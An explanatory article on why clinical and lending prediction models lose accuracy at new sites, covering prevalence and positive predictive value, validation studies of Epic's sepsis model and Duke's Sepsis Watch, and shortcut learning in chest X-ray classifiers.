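# When a Model Trained at One Hospital or Bank Is Deployed at Another

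## What changes when a predictive model moves to another organisation?

A predictive model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely an outcome is from information already on record. Hospitals use such models to spot patients who are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and to find signs of disease in X-ray images. Banks use them to estimate which borrowers will stop paying. Building a model requires data on many past cases and people who can analyse it, so many organisations buy or borrow one built elsewhere. Some of these models work about as well in the new organisation; others lose much of their accuracy, or stay accurate but are of little use.

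*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) reports that people who build models from hospital records commonly see performance drop at a second hospital. Adding that hospital's data to the training set raises performance again, but it can then fall to nearly random at a third. The article argues a position and does not count cases, so it is not evidence of how common the problem is. Lasko, Strobl and Stead also know of no experiment that measures how much of the drop comes from builders' mistakes and how much from real differences between hospitals.

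A site is one organisation, or one of its branches, with its own people, records and working practices. Lasko and colleagues also count the same hospital at a later date as a separate site. A cross-site failure occurs when a model predicts clearly worse, or is clearly less useful, at another site than at the one that built it.

### From past records to an alert

To build a model that gives early warning of sepsis, a hospital's developers gather the records of several years' admissions. For each patient they pick out the inputs, such as temperature, heart rate, blood test results and age, and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. The label might be a sepsis diagnosis in the patient's file. A fitting procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set how much each input counts, until the output separates patients with the label from those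 without it.

From then on, the model turns a new patient's inputs into a score, which staff can often read as a probability. The hospital picks an alert threshold, and any score above it triggers an action, such as messaging a nurse to go and examine the patient. A lender's model has the same parts. The inputs might be income, debts and repayment history, the label might be a payment 90 days late, and the action might be refusing the application.

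A second hospital that installs the sepsis model inherits its list of inputs and its parameters, which reflect the first hospital's label. It often gets a suggested threshold as well, which it may be able to change. The second hospital supplies the patients, the instruments and habits that produce the input values, the staff who respond to alerts, and the treatment that follows. Small differences in what it supplies can matter. Two hospitals that both use LOINC, a standard list of codes for laboratory tests, may file the same test under different codes, and a model that looks for one code will not find the other. The label can differ too. Lasko and colleagues attribute part of the drop in performance of a sepsis score from Epic, a vendor of hospital record software, to a more careful definition of sepsis in the outside test.

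Users easily forget that the inherited label also ties the score to one specific question. In 1997 researchers published a model that predicted death from pneumonia. They wanted to know which patients could safely go home, but their records came from patients in hospital, so the model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual inpatient care. They stated their assumption that low-risk patients would be about as likely to survive at home.

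The assumption fails for patients with asthma. Doctors were more likely to send these patients straight to intensive care, so they survived more often than other pneumonia patients, and a model fitted to such records predicts a lower risk of death for people with asthma. At home, without that care, they would be much less likely to survive. A team that spotted the problem in 2015 changed the weight on asthma by hand, and later writers blamed machine learning for missing the context. Lasko and colleagues reject both responses, and I think they are right about at least the second, because the model correctly estimated survival with the usual care, while its users wanted to know who would survive at home.

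### The basic measures, and what prevalence does to them

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it does not flag. Yerushalmy introduced both terms for diagnostic tests in 1947, according to Feinstein's *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*. Both measures depend on the threshold for flagging a case. Raising it produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases.

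Nurses who answer alerts mostly notice a different quantity, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. It depends on sensitivity and specificity and also on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition. *On Uncertainty in Medical Testing* (2022) gives the formula, which follows from Bayes' rule. With prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *t*:

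positive predictive value = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*))

The numerator is the share of all patients who have the condition and are flagged. The denominator adds the share who are flagged but don't have it.

Two further measures use the scores themselves. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of the cases with a predicted risk of 10% turn out positive.

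Suppose two hospitals run the same sepsis model with the same threshold, and it has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.88 at both. Sepsis affects 7% of patients at the first hospital and 2% at the second.

| Per 1,000 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 42 | 12 |
| Patients without sepsis | 930 | 980 |
| Of these, flagged | about 112 | about 118 |
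| All alerts | about 154 | about 130 |
| Positive predictive value | about 27% | about 9% |
| Alerts per true case | about 4 | about 11 |

Staff at the second hospital answer nearly as many alerts as staff at the first but find fewer than a third as many septic patients. Yet the AUROC is identical if scores have the same distribution at both hospitals among septic patients and among non-septic patients. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen septic patient scores higher than a randomly chosen non-septic patient, so it doesn't depend on how many of each a hospital has. A vendor could truthfully quote the same AUROC to both hospitals.

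Calibration does get worse. If the model was well calibrated at the first hospital, a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has a true risk of only about 10% at the second. Lasko and colleagues consider differences in prevalence easy to adjust for, at least in simple linear models. But correcting the probabilities does not change how the model ranks patients. To return to a positive predictive value of 27% while still catching 60% of septic patients, the second hospital would need a specificity of about 0.97, which it cannot reach by raising the threshold without missing more of those patients. Whether 11 checks per case is too many depends on how long a check takes and how much harm a missed case causes.

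Buyers may not expect this. *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* notes that physicians often fail to work out the positive predictive value of a mammogram. The calculation is the same for a sepsis alert.

Hospitals rarely differ only in prevalence. Many conditions have subtypes, some easier to predict than others, so a different mix of subtypes also changes sensitivity and specificity. Measured performance can even improve, because a test set full of easy negative cases makes a model look better than it is.

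### Ways of testing a model before relying on it

External validation means testing a model on data from a site that did not supply its training data. Local validation means testing it on data from the organisation that will use it. A good result from a hospital across the country is external validation, but it does not show how the model will perform with the buyer's own prevalence, codes and habits. Silent evaluation runs the model on live cases while hiding its output from the people making decisions. This shows whether the inputs arrive in time to be useful, which may not be clear from old records. Because staff do not see the alerts, the alerts cannot change the outcomes the hospital uses to judge them.

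What a successful test shows about a model depends on how the test population relates to the one the model was built on. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heart disease model built on patients in Manchester hospitals. Testing it across all British hospitals assesses what the paper calls generalisability, because the Manchester patients belong to that larger group. Testing it on people who visit a family doctor assesses transportability, because they are separate from the original population. Developers usually fit a model to minimise error on the training data, which guarantees neither generalisability nor transportability.

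### Early attempts, 1961 to 1981

Doctors ran into the problem with the first diagnostic programs. *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (Warner, Toronto and colleagues, 1961) described a program for congenital heart disease from a laboratory in Salt Lake City. For each of 33 diagnoses, including "normal", a table gave the probability that a patient would have each of 50 findings, such as age, murmurs and blueness of the skin. The figures came from published data, the records of 1,035 patients referred to the laboratory, and, for rare defects, estimates. The computer multiplied the probabilities for a patient's findings, weighted each diagnosis by how common it was, and printed the most likely diagnoses. In 36 cases, its first choice was correct at least as often as those of three experienced cardiologists.

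Warner and colleagues expected the frequency of each disease and the ages of patients to vary between populations. They wrote that the other probabilities "should remain constant from one laboratory to the next". For example, a murmur should be as common among patients with a given heart defect in Seattle as in Salt Lake City.

Lasko and colleagues report that, contrary to that expectation, the model failed on outside data. In 1966, Bruce and Yarnall found similar failures between three sites, which they blamed on differences in the probabilities that were supposed to stay constant.

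Veasy, Warner and Toronto, of the Salt Lake City group, gave a milder account in *Computer Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (1968). They reported that Bruce had found the approach workable on a small series of patients, though with somewhat different probabilities. Gustafson had seen the computer beat six physicians, but with a modified version of the table, so this did not test the original. The Salt Lake City group had also revised their own figures. After reviewing 637 cases, they raised the frequency of atrial septal defect, a hole between the heart's upper chambers, from 0.081 to 0.160. They now warned that figures reflecting their patients "could be quite different for another laboratory". The warning comes in a passage about how common each disease is, so it is not clear that they were retreating from the 1961 claim about symptoms.

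A model can also lose accuracy on new patients because of overfitting, which means it relies on patterns that are present in its training data only by chance. Herzig (1976), in a master's thesis reviewing the field, describes an early heart program that was right for 82% of the 1,184 patients whose records supplied its probabilities, but for 60% of 125 others. Overfitting can cause such a gap even within one hospital, and Lasko and colleagues believe that it accounts for a noticeable share of reported cross-site failures without being recognised.

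Lasko and colleagues recount that in 1973 Feinstein argued against using probabilities to diagnose patients, because the accuracy of observations, the prevalence of diseases and even the definitions of findings varied too much between sites. He also had two objections that better data from more hospitals would not have resolved. In *An Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning*, Feinstein (1974) held that a probability cannot replace the direct evidence of a good test, and that it does not explain what has gone wrong in the patient's body.

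The doubts of Tim de Dombal carry more weight with me than Feinstein's, since he had a working system to lose.

 

De Dombal's group in Leeds ran a program for acute abdominal pain that, in Herzig's summary, made 25 errors in 304 patients, against 62 by the most senior clinician to see each case. It was still unclear whether the program would work outside Leeds. Surveys of 1,500 patients with inflammatory bowel disease, 6,000 with acute abdominal pain and 1,300 with bleeding in the upper gut then showed that both the frequency of diseases and the probability of symptoms in each disease varied with geography. The variation was large enough that de Dombal, Staniland and Clamp (1981), in *Geographical variation in disease presentation*, called it a "considerable potential threat" to any automated system.

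They did not give up on the idea, but wanted large multinational collections of cases, with diseases and symptoms defined in advance. De Dombal had some evidence that pooling cases would help. Probabilities pooled from many sites worked much better at each contributing site than probabilities borrowed from another site, though not quite as well as the site's own.

Distribution shift and goal mismatch are two possible explanations for a model's failure at a new site, and both need testing against the modern cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as a lower rate of sepsis or a different code for a blood test. Goal mismatch arises when the receiving organisation wants a different outcome predicted, weighs errors differently or uses the score for a different action. It can make a model useless even if its predictions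 are as accurate as before.

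## How well did sepsis scores work outside the hospitals that built them?

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* cites a meta-analysis in which an average of 24.4% of patients died within 30 days. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and speed seems to matter. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But early signs such as fever and a fast pulse also accompany many milder illnesses, so staff can miss sepsis. An alert helps only if it arrives before they have recognised it.

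No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis or when it began, so researchers construct the label from the records. Most of the recent studies use Sepsis-3, an international definition from 2016. It requires a worsening of at least two points on SOFA, a scale of organ failure, and a suspected infection, which researchers infer when staff order both antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid. The label therefore depends partly on what doctors do, because a septic patient whom nobody tests or treats is counted as not having sepsis.

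### Epic's first model at Michigan

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The company had developed and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters (visits or stays), according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk. It gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites.

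*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the score on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the score had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of the hospitalisations, so for every 1,000 hospitalisations, the score flagged about 22 of the 66 with sepsis and about 159 of the 934 without it, a positive predictive value of 12%.

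The argument with Epic that followed was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to label cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* quotes the researchers' objection that billing practice differs between services and between hospitals. Hospitals also assign billing codes after the fact, so the codes don't record the hour sepsis began, which is needed to judge whether a warning came early. The Michigan team used diagnosis codes too, but only in combination with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. They also counted cases that met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

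In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but called a definition of sepsis based on billing codes alone "imprecise". Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the Michigan study, wrote on Twitter that nobody should be "dunking" on Epic. Singh blamed the discrepancy between Epic's results and Michigan's on Epic's unusual choice of label.

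If Singh is right, part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's range was not caused by moving the model to Michigan. The same test with the same label might also have produced a disappointing figure at the three sites Epic used.

The model's inputs include antibiotics, which raises a similar doubt. A doctor who suspects sepsis prescribes them, the prescription raises the score, and the patient later meets the definition of sepsis. The model then appears to have predicted what the doctor already suspected, a problem researchers call label leakage. Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested for it on 77,582 further Michigan encounters and found an overall AUROC of 0.62, much as before. When they restricted the model to data from before any test or treatment for sepsis, its accuracy was no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

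That result shows a serious weakness in an early-warning system, but the weakness isn't clearly caused by moving the model between hospitals, because leakage would inflate the model's measured performance at any hospital where doctors prescribe antibiotics on suspicion.

### Nine more hospitals, then Houston

Lyons and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence on the effect of site. They evaluated version 1 on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network, from January 2020 to June 2022. Because one team evaluated all nine hospitals, differing definitions are less likely to explain the differences among them. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital from Lyons's team for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The table orders the hospitals by how common sepsis was.

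| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

At all nine hospitals, the model performed below the range Epic reported. It did little better than guessing at hospitals A and B, which together supplied about 40% of the encounters.

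A high sepsis rate does not by itself lower AUROC, so the likelier cause is the kind of patient these hospitals treat. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis may be hard to tell apart from very sick patients' other problems, and they conclude that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. Hospital H does not fit the pattern well, because its sepsis rate was about average and its AUROC was 0.60.

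Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, evaluated the model's alerts in two county emergency departments in Houston. They examined all 145,885 adult encounters in 2023, using Epic's recommended threshold of 6. Doctors and nurses saw a pop-up when they opened the chart of a patient above the threshold. The alert appeared in 7,183 encounters, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them, a positive predictive value of 7.6%. The sensitivity over the same window was 14.7%.

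Ostermayer and colleagues also counted sepsis at any point in the stay, even if it began before the alert. This raised the sensitivity to about 41% and the positive predictive value to 31%, but half of those alerts came after the sepsis had started, and the median lead time was 0 minutes.

The six-hour figures are approximate. Ostermayer and colleagues report 550 cases in which sepsis followed within six hours of an alert in one place and 1,126 in another. Their 14.7% also leaves out septic patients whose alert came at the wrong time. Dividing 550 by all 5,433 septic encounters gives about 10%. Under any of these figures, the alert usually came too late or not at all.

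Their explanation for the poor results is less convincing. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black and many were poor, and the researchers think this mix probably differed from the one Epic used and affected the alert's accuracy. They did not report accuracy by race, so this is a guess. They also write that Epic classified sepsis by lactic acid values when it built the model, which conflicts with the Michigan account that Epic used billing codes.

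### The Northwell review

In March 2026, Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, published a review of all the external validation studies they could find of Epic's predictive tools, 22 in total. For the sepsis model, they calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.65. The 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, is entirely below Epic's range.

The pooled figure is less informative than it seems. Nine of its eleven sets of results come from Lyons and colleagues, and the other two come from the Michigan studies. The Houston study is missing because it did not report an AUROC. Patel and colleagues provide a more useful figure, estimating that 99.7% of the variation among the results reflects real differences rather than chance. A hospital that expects the average of 0.65 could get 0.54 or 0.72.

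The two Michigan studies used the same threshold and found nearly the same AUROC, but the positive predictive value was 12% in the study where 6.6% of patients had sepsis and 8% in the one where 4.9% did.

Epic's tools varied in how much accuracy they lost. The Deterioration Index, which predicts death on the ward or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, against 0.80 at Epic's own sites. The model for unplanned readmission scored 0.70 against Epic's 0.73. The differences were larger for a model of patients' risk of dying within the next year or so (0.76 against 0.89) and one that predicts missed appointments (0.62 against 0.77). So hospitals can't assume that a vendor's figure is always inflated, or inflated by a standard amount.

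Epic replied that the review mostly covered first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. A spokesperson said that customers can adapt the current sepsis model to their own site, and that the call for local validation matches Epic's own guidance. Both points are fair, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1 in August 2025.

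### Version 2

Epic released the second version in November 2022. It replaces the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also refit the model on their own records, for which Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2.

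Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The team, which included Wong and Singh from the 2021 study, analysed 227,091 encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. To compare the sites, they found the cutoff score at each that would catch 60% of septic patients.

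| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Septic encounters excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
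| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These AUROCs match or beat the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, except Michigan's, which is slightly below that range. Oregon had a lower AUROC than MetroHealth but a higher positive predictive value, because sepsis was about three times as common at Oregon.

The model did best at the two systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues think it is better at spotting infections that patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, where sepsis tends to be more complicated. Michigan and Oregon also contributed only large referral hospitals. That fits the pattern Lyons and colleagues found for version 1.

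The reported sensitivities leave out some septic patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, has come back, because the scores vary too much before then. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic within that hour without a result. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of septic encounters, so a sensitivity of 60% among the rest means that the model caught only about 42% of all septic encounters. At Emory the equivalent figure is about 54%. The size of this loss depends on how fast the buyer's own hospital draws blood and runs the test.

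Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 in the background on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%, and version 2 performed better at every site. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new design, because all four systems had retrained version 2 on their own records before using it, whereas version 1 came with fixed weights.

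For the same reason, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge, the study can't show how version 2 performs when a hospital installs it as supplied. The spread of scores from 14 to 37 shows that a hospital shouldn't copy another's threshold, but it is hard to interpret because retraining may itself have shifted the scale of the scores.

The alerts may also have improved the model's measured results, because staff could see them. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then help to label the patient as septic. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed since the switch to version 2. The hospitals had already been acting on version 1's alerts, which makes a sudden change in behaviour less likely.

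They also repeated the test using only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This is the clearest improvement on version 1, whose accuracy fell sharply in a similar test. Among the cases the model caught, the median warning before staff reacted ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

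*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the missing test of the model without local retraining. The model ran at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston between August and October 2024, and staff were not shown its scores. Of 31,951 hospitalisations, 1,049 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86, at the top of Epic's range. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%.

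So the model kept its accuracy when it moved to Tufts, at least on this measure and in one regional system. The figure is higher than the one from Michigan's retrained copy, though that may only reflect easier patients. Neither team ran both the retrained and unretrained forms on the same patients, so their results don't show what retraining adds. The definition of sepsis also matters. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC of a single retrained copy ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

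### One result per patient, or one per score

Tuttle and colleagues analysed the same hospitalisations in a second way and got an AUROC of 0.62 instead of 0.86.

The model produces a score every 15 minutes, so a three-day stay yields 288 scores. A per-patient analysis uses one of these scores, usually the highest before sepsis began, to test whether the model ever flagged the patient in time. A per-prediction analysis tests whether each score was followed by sepsis within a set number of hours.

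Suppose a patient's score stays above the threshold for five hours on Monday, producing 20 high scores, and the patient becomes septic on Thursday. Those scores count as one success if researchers check only whether the model ever flagged the patient before onset, but as 20 false alarms if they check whether sepsis began within 12 hours of each score.

For septic patients, the Tufts per-patient analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so Monday's alarms would not count. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this makes the model look better than it is, because it selects scores using the time sepsis began, which no nurse knows at that point. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with it, which left little time for false alarms.

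The expected workload depends heavily on how the score is evaluated. At Tufts the positive predictive value was 14.5% when calculated per patient but about 4% per prediction, which raised the number of false alerts for every true one from 6 to 24. Wong and colleagues found the same drop at their four systems. Only 2% to 4% of high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours, so staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one case. With a 12-hour window, they would have to evaluate between 21 and 35.

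The two studies' AUROCs agree less well. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction with the 12-hour window, far above the 0.62 at Tufts. Local retraining may explain some of the difference, but how the AUROCs were calculated probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues computed an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared patients who had been in hospital equally long. Most sepsis at Tufts began within 12 hours of arrival, and high scores were also most common in the first two hours. If an analysis pools scores from all hours, the AUROC rises somewhat just because the model scores new arrivals higher than patients on their fifth day.

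The figure a hospital should use depends on what happens after a high score. If the patient is put on a watch list once, the per-patient result is a reasonable guide. If every high score interrupts a nurse, the per-prediction result is closer to the nurse's experience.

Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend. In their simulation, an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, though not the proportion that were false. But Tuttle and colleagues found that with an eight-hour mute, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. They suspect that many patients who go on to develop sepsis set off a false alarm early, and the mute then silences the alert that would have come in time.

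### Sepsis Watch goes to Ohio

Duke University's Sepsis Watch is the best-documented case of a sepsis model that moved to another organisation with little loss of performance. Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues trained it on patients admitted to a large academic hospital in North Carolina between October 2014 and December 2015 (*Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, 2020). The model is a recurrent neural network, which reads a patient's data as a sequence and can pick up a trend such as falling blood pressure. Duke has used it since November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) cautioned that its lessons from a single centre might not apply in other settings.

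*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on records of 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community hospital system in northeast Ohio. Two of the departments, Akron City and Barberton, are part of hospitals, and the other two stand alone. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, describes the method in detail.

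The study defined sepsis as Duke had in training. A patient counted as septic once they had at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate, along with a blood culture order and a sign of organ damage. Valan and colleagues excluded patients who met this definition within an hour of arrival and followed the others for up to 36 hours. The model ran every hour. An alert counted as correct only if the patient became septic within the next 12 hours, and each alert muted further alerts for eight hours. This is stricter than checking whether the model ever flagged the patient.

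| | Akron City | Barberton | Green | Wadsworth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 121,131 | 48,244 | 22,893 | 12,737 |
| Sepsis rate | 3.83% | 3.70% | 1.05% | 1.92% |
| AUROC | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.928 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.8 | 73% | 71% | 78% | 74% |
| Positive predictive value | 21% | 20% | 14% | 18% |
| Alerts per day | 25 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Average warning, in hours | 4.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

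Valan and colleagues quote several AUROCs for the model at Duke, from 0.83 to 0.943, and its AUROC at Summa was only slightly below the highest of these. A single threshold gave similar sensitivity in all four departments. The model performed about equally well for Black and white patients. Valan and colleagues describe no local retraining, and note that it requires staff, expertise and computing power that a hospital may not have.

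The model had its highest AUROC at the Green department but also its lowest positive predictive value, because sepsis was so rare there. To reach a positive predictive value of 20%, Green would have to raise the threshold until the model caught only 27% of septic patients. At Akron City, the model could reach the same value while catching 76% of septic patients.

The results warrant caution because most of the researchers worked at Duke, which built the model, and they tested it on old records, so nobody at Summa had to act on an alert. They also did not check whether the model was flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, the problem that undermined Epic's first version. Sepsis Watch uses medications among its inputs, and its definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered a blood culture. The average warning of about four hours is counted back from when a patient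 met that definition, and the doctor may have suspected sepsis well before then.

The setting may also have helped Sepsis Watch. Every patient in the test came through an emergency department, and the second version of Epic's model also did best where most sepsis began there, with AUROCs of 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth. Valan and colleagues did not run Epic's model on the Summa patients, so it remains unclear whether Sepsis Watch transfers better or was tested in an easier setting.

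## Why do medical image classifiers lose accuracy at new hospitals?

Pneumonia clouds the lungs in much the same way everywhere, but an X-ray also carries traces of the machine that took it, the software that processed it and the way staff positioned the patient. Hospitals differ in these traces and in how much disease they see, so a classifier can use the traces to predict the disease. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a cue that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it.

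### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Most X-ray classifiers of the past decade are convolutional neural networks. Such a network passes small filters over the image to detect simple patterns such as edges, combines these into more complex patterns, and converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts the filters to reduce the error on labelled images, which reinforces any pattern that predicts the label, even if it lies outside the lungs.

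*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Labels taken from radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

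Suppose developers train a network on a mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH images. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens vary between hospitals. The network can reduce its error a lot by raising its estimate to about 34% when it detects Mount Sinai's token and lowering it to about 1% when it doesn't. A bright token is also easier to detect than a faint haze in the lungs, so the network learns to rely on the token. This still works on new images from the same two hospitals, so the test results look excellent. A third hospital uses different tokens, so that part of the prediction is useless there.

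Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the mixed test images by hospital alone, without looking at them, gives an AUROC of 0.861. About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. In a random pair with one image of each kind, this method therefore ranks the pneumonia image higher about 74% of the time. Nearly all the remaining pairs are ties between images from the same hospital, which count as half.

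The team then trained networks on one hospital or both. The table gives the AUROC on each set of test images.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on a mixture of their images. Within either hospital, it did about as well as a network trained there alone, so most of the apparent gain came from recognizing which hospital an image came from. In Indiana it scored below 0.931 but was still the best of the three networks, so pooling the data did no visible harm there. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia.

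A separate network trained to identify an image's source was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. Covering up the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

The same problem can occur within a single hospital. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a Mount Sinai test set was taken on the wards or in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

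To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the share of cases from each hospital changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
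| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did as well in Indiana as where it was trained. The more the rates differed, the better it appeared to do where it was trained. Its decline in Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

Shortcuts may not explain all of the loss in the original comparison. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The standard for labeling Mount Sinai's images was also looser, since an image counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

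### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The teams had few positive images, so they took these from one source and the negatives from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. In such a dataset, a network can classify every image correctly by recognising its source, without detecting any disease.

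The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Valencia images, expecting them to learn fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These networks also did much worse on the first dataset than on Valencia images.

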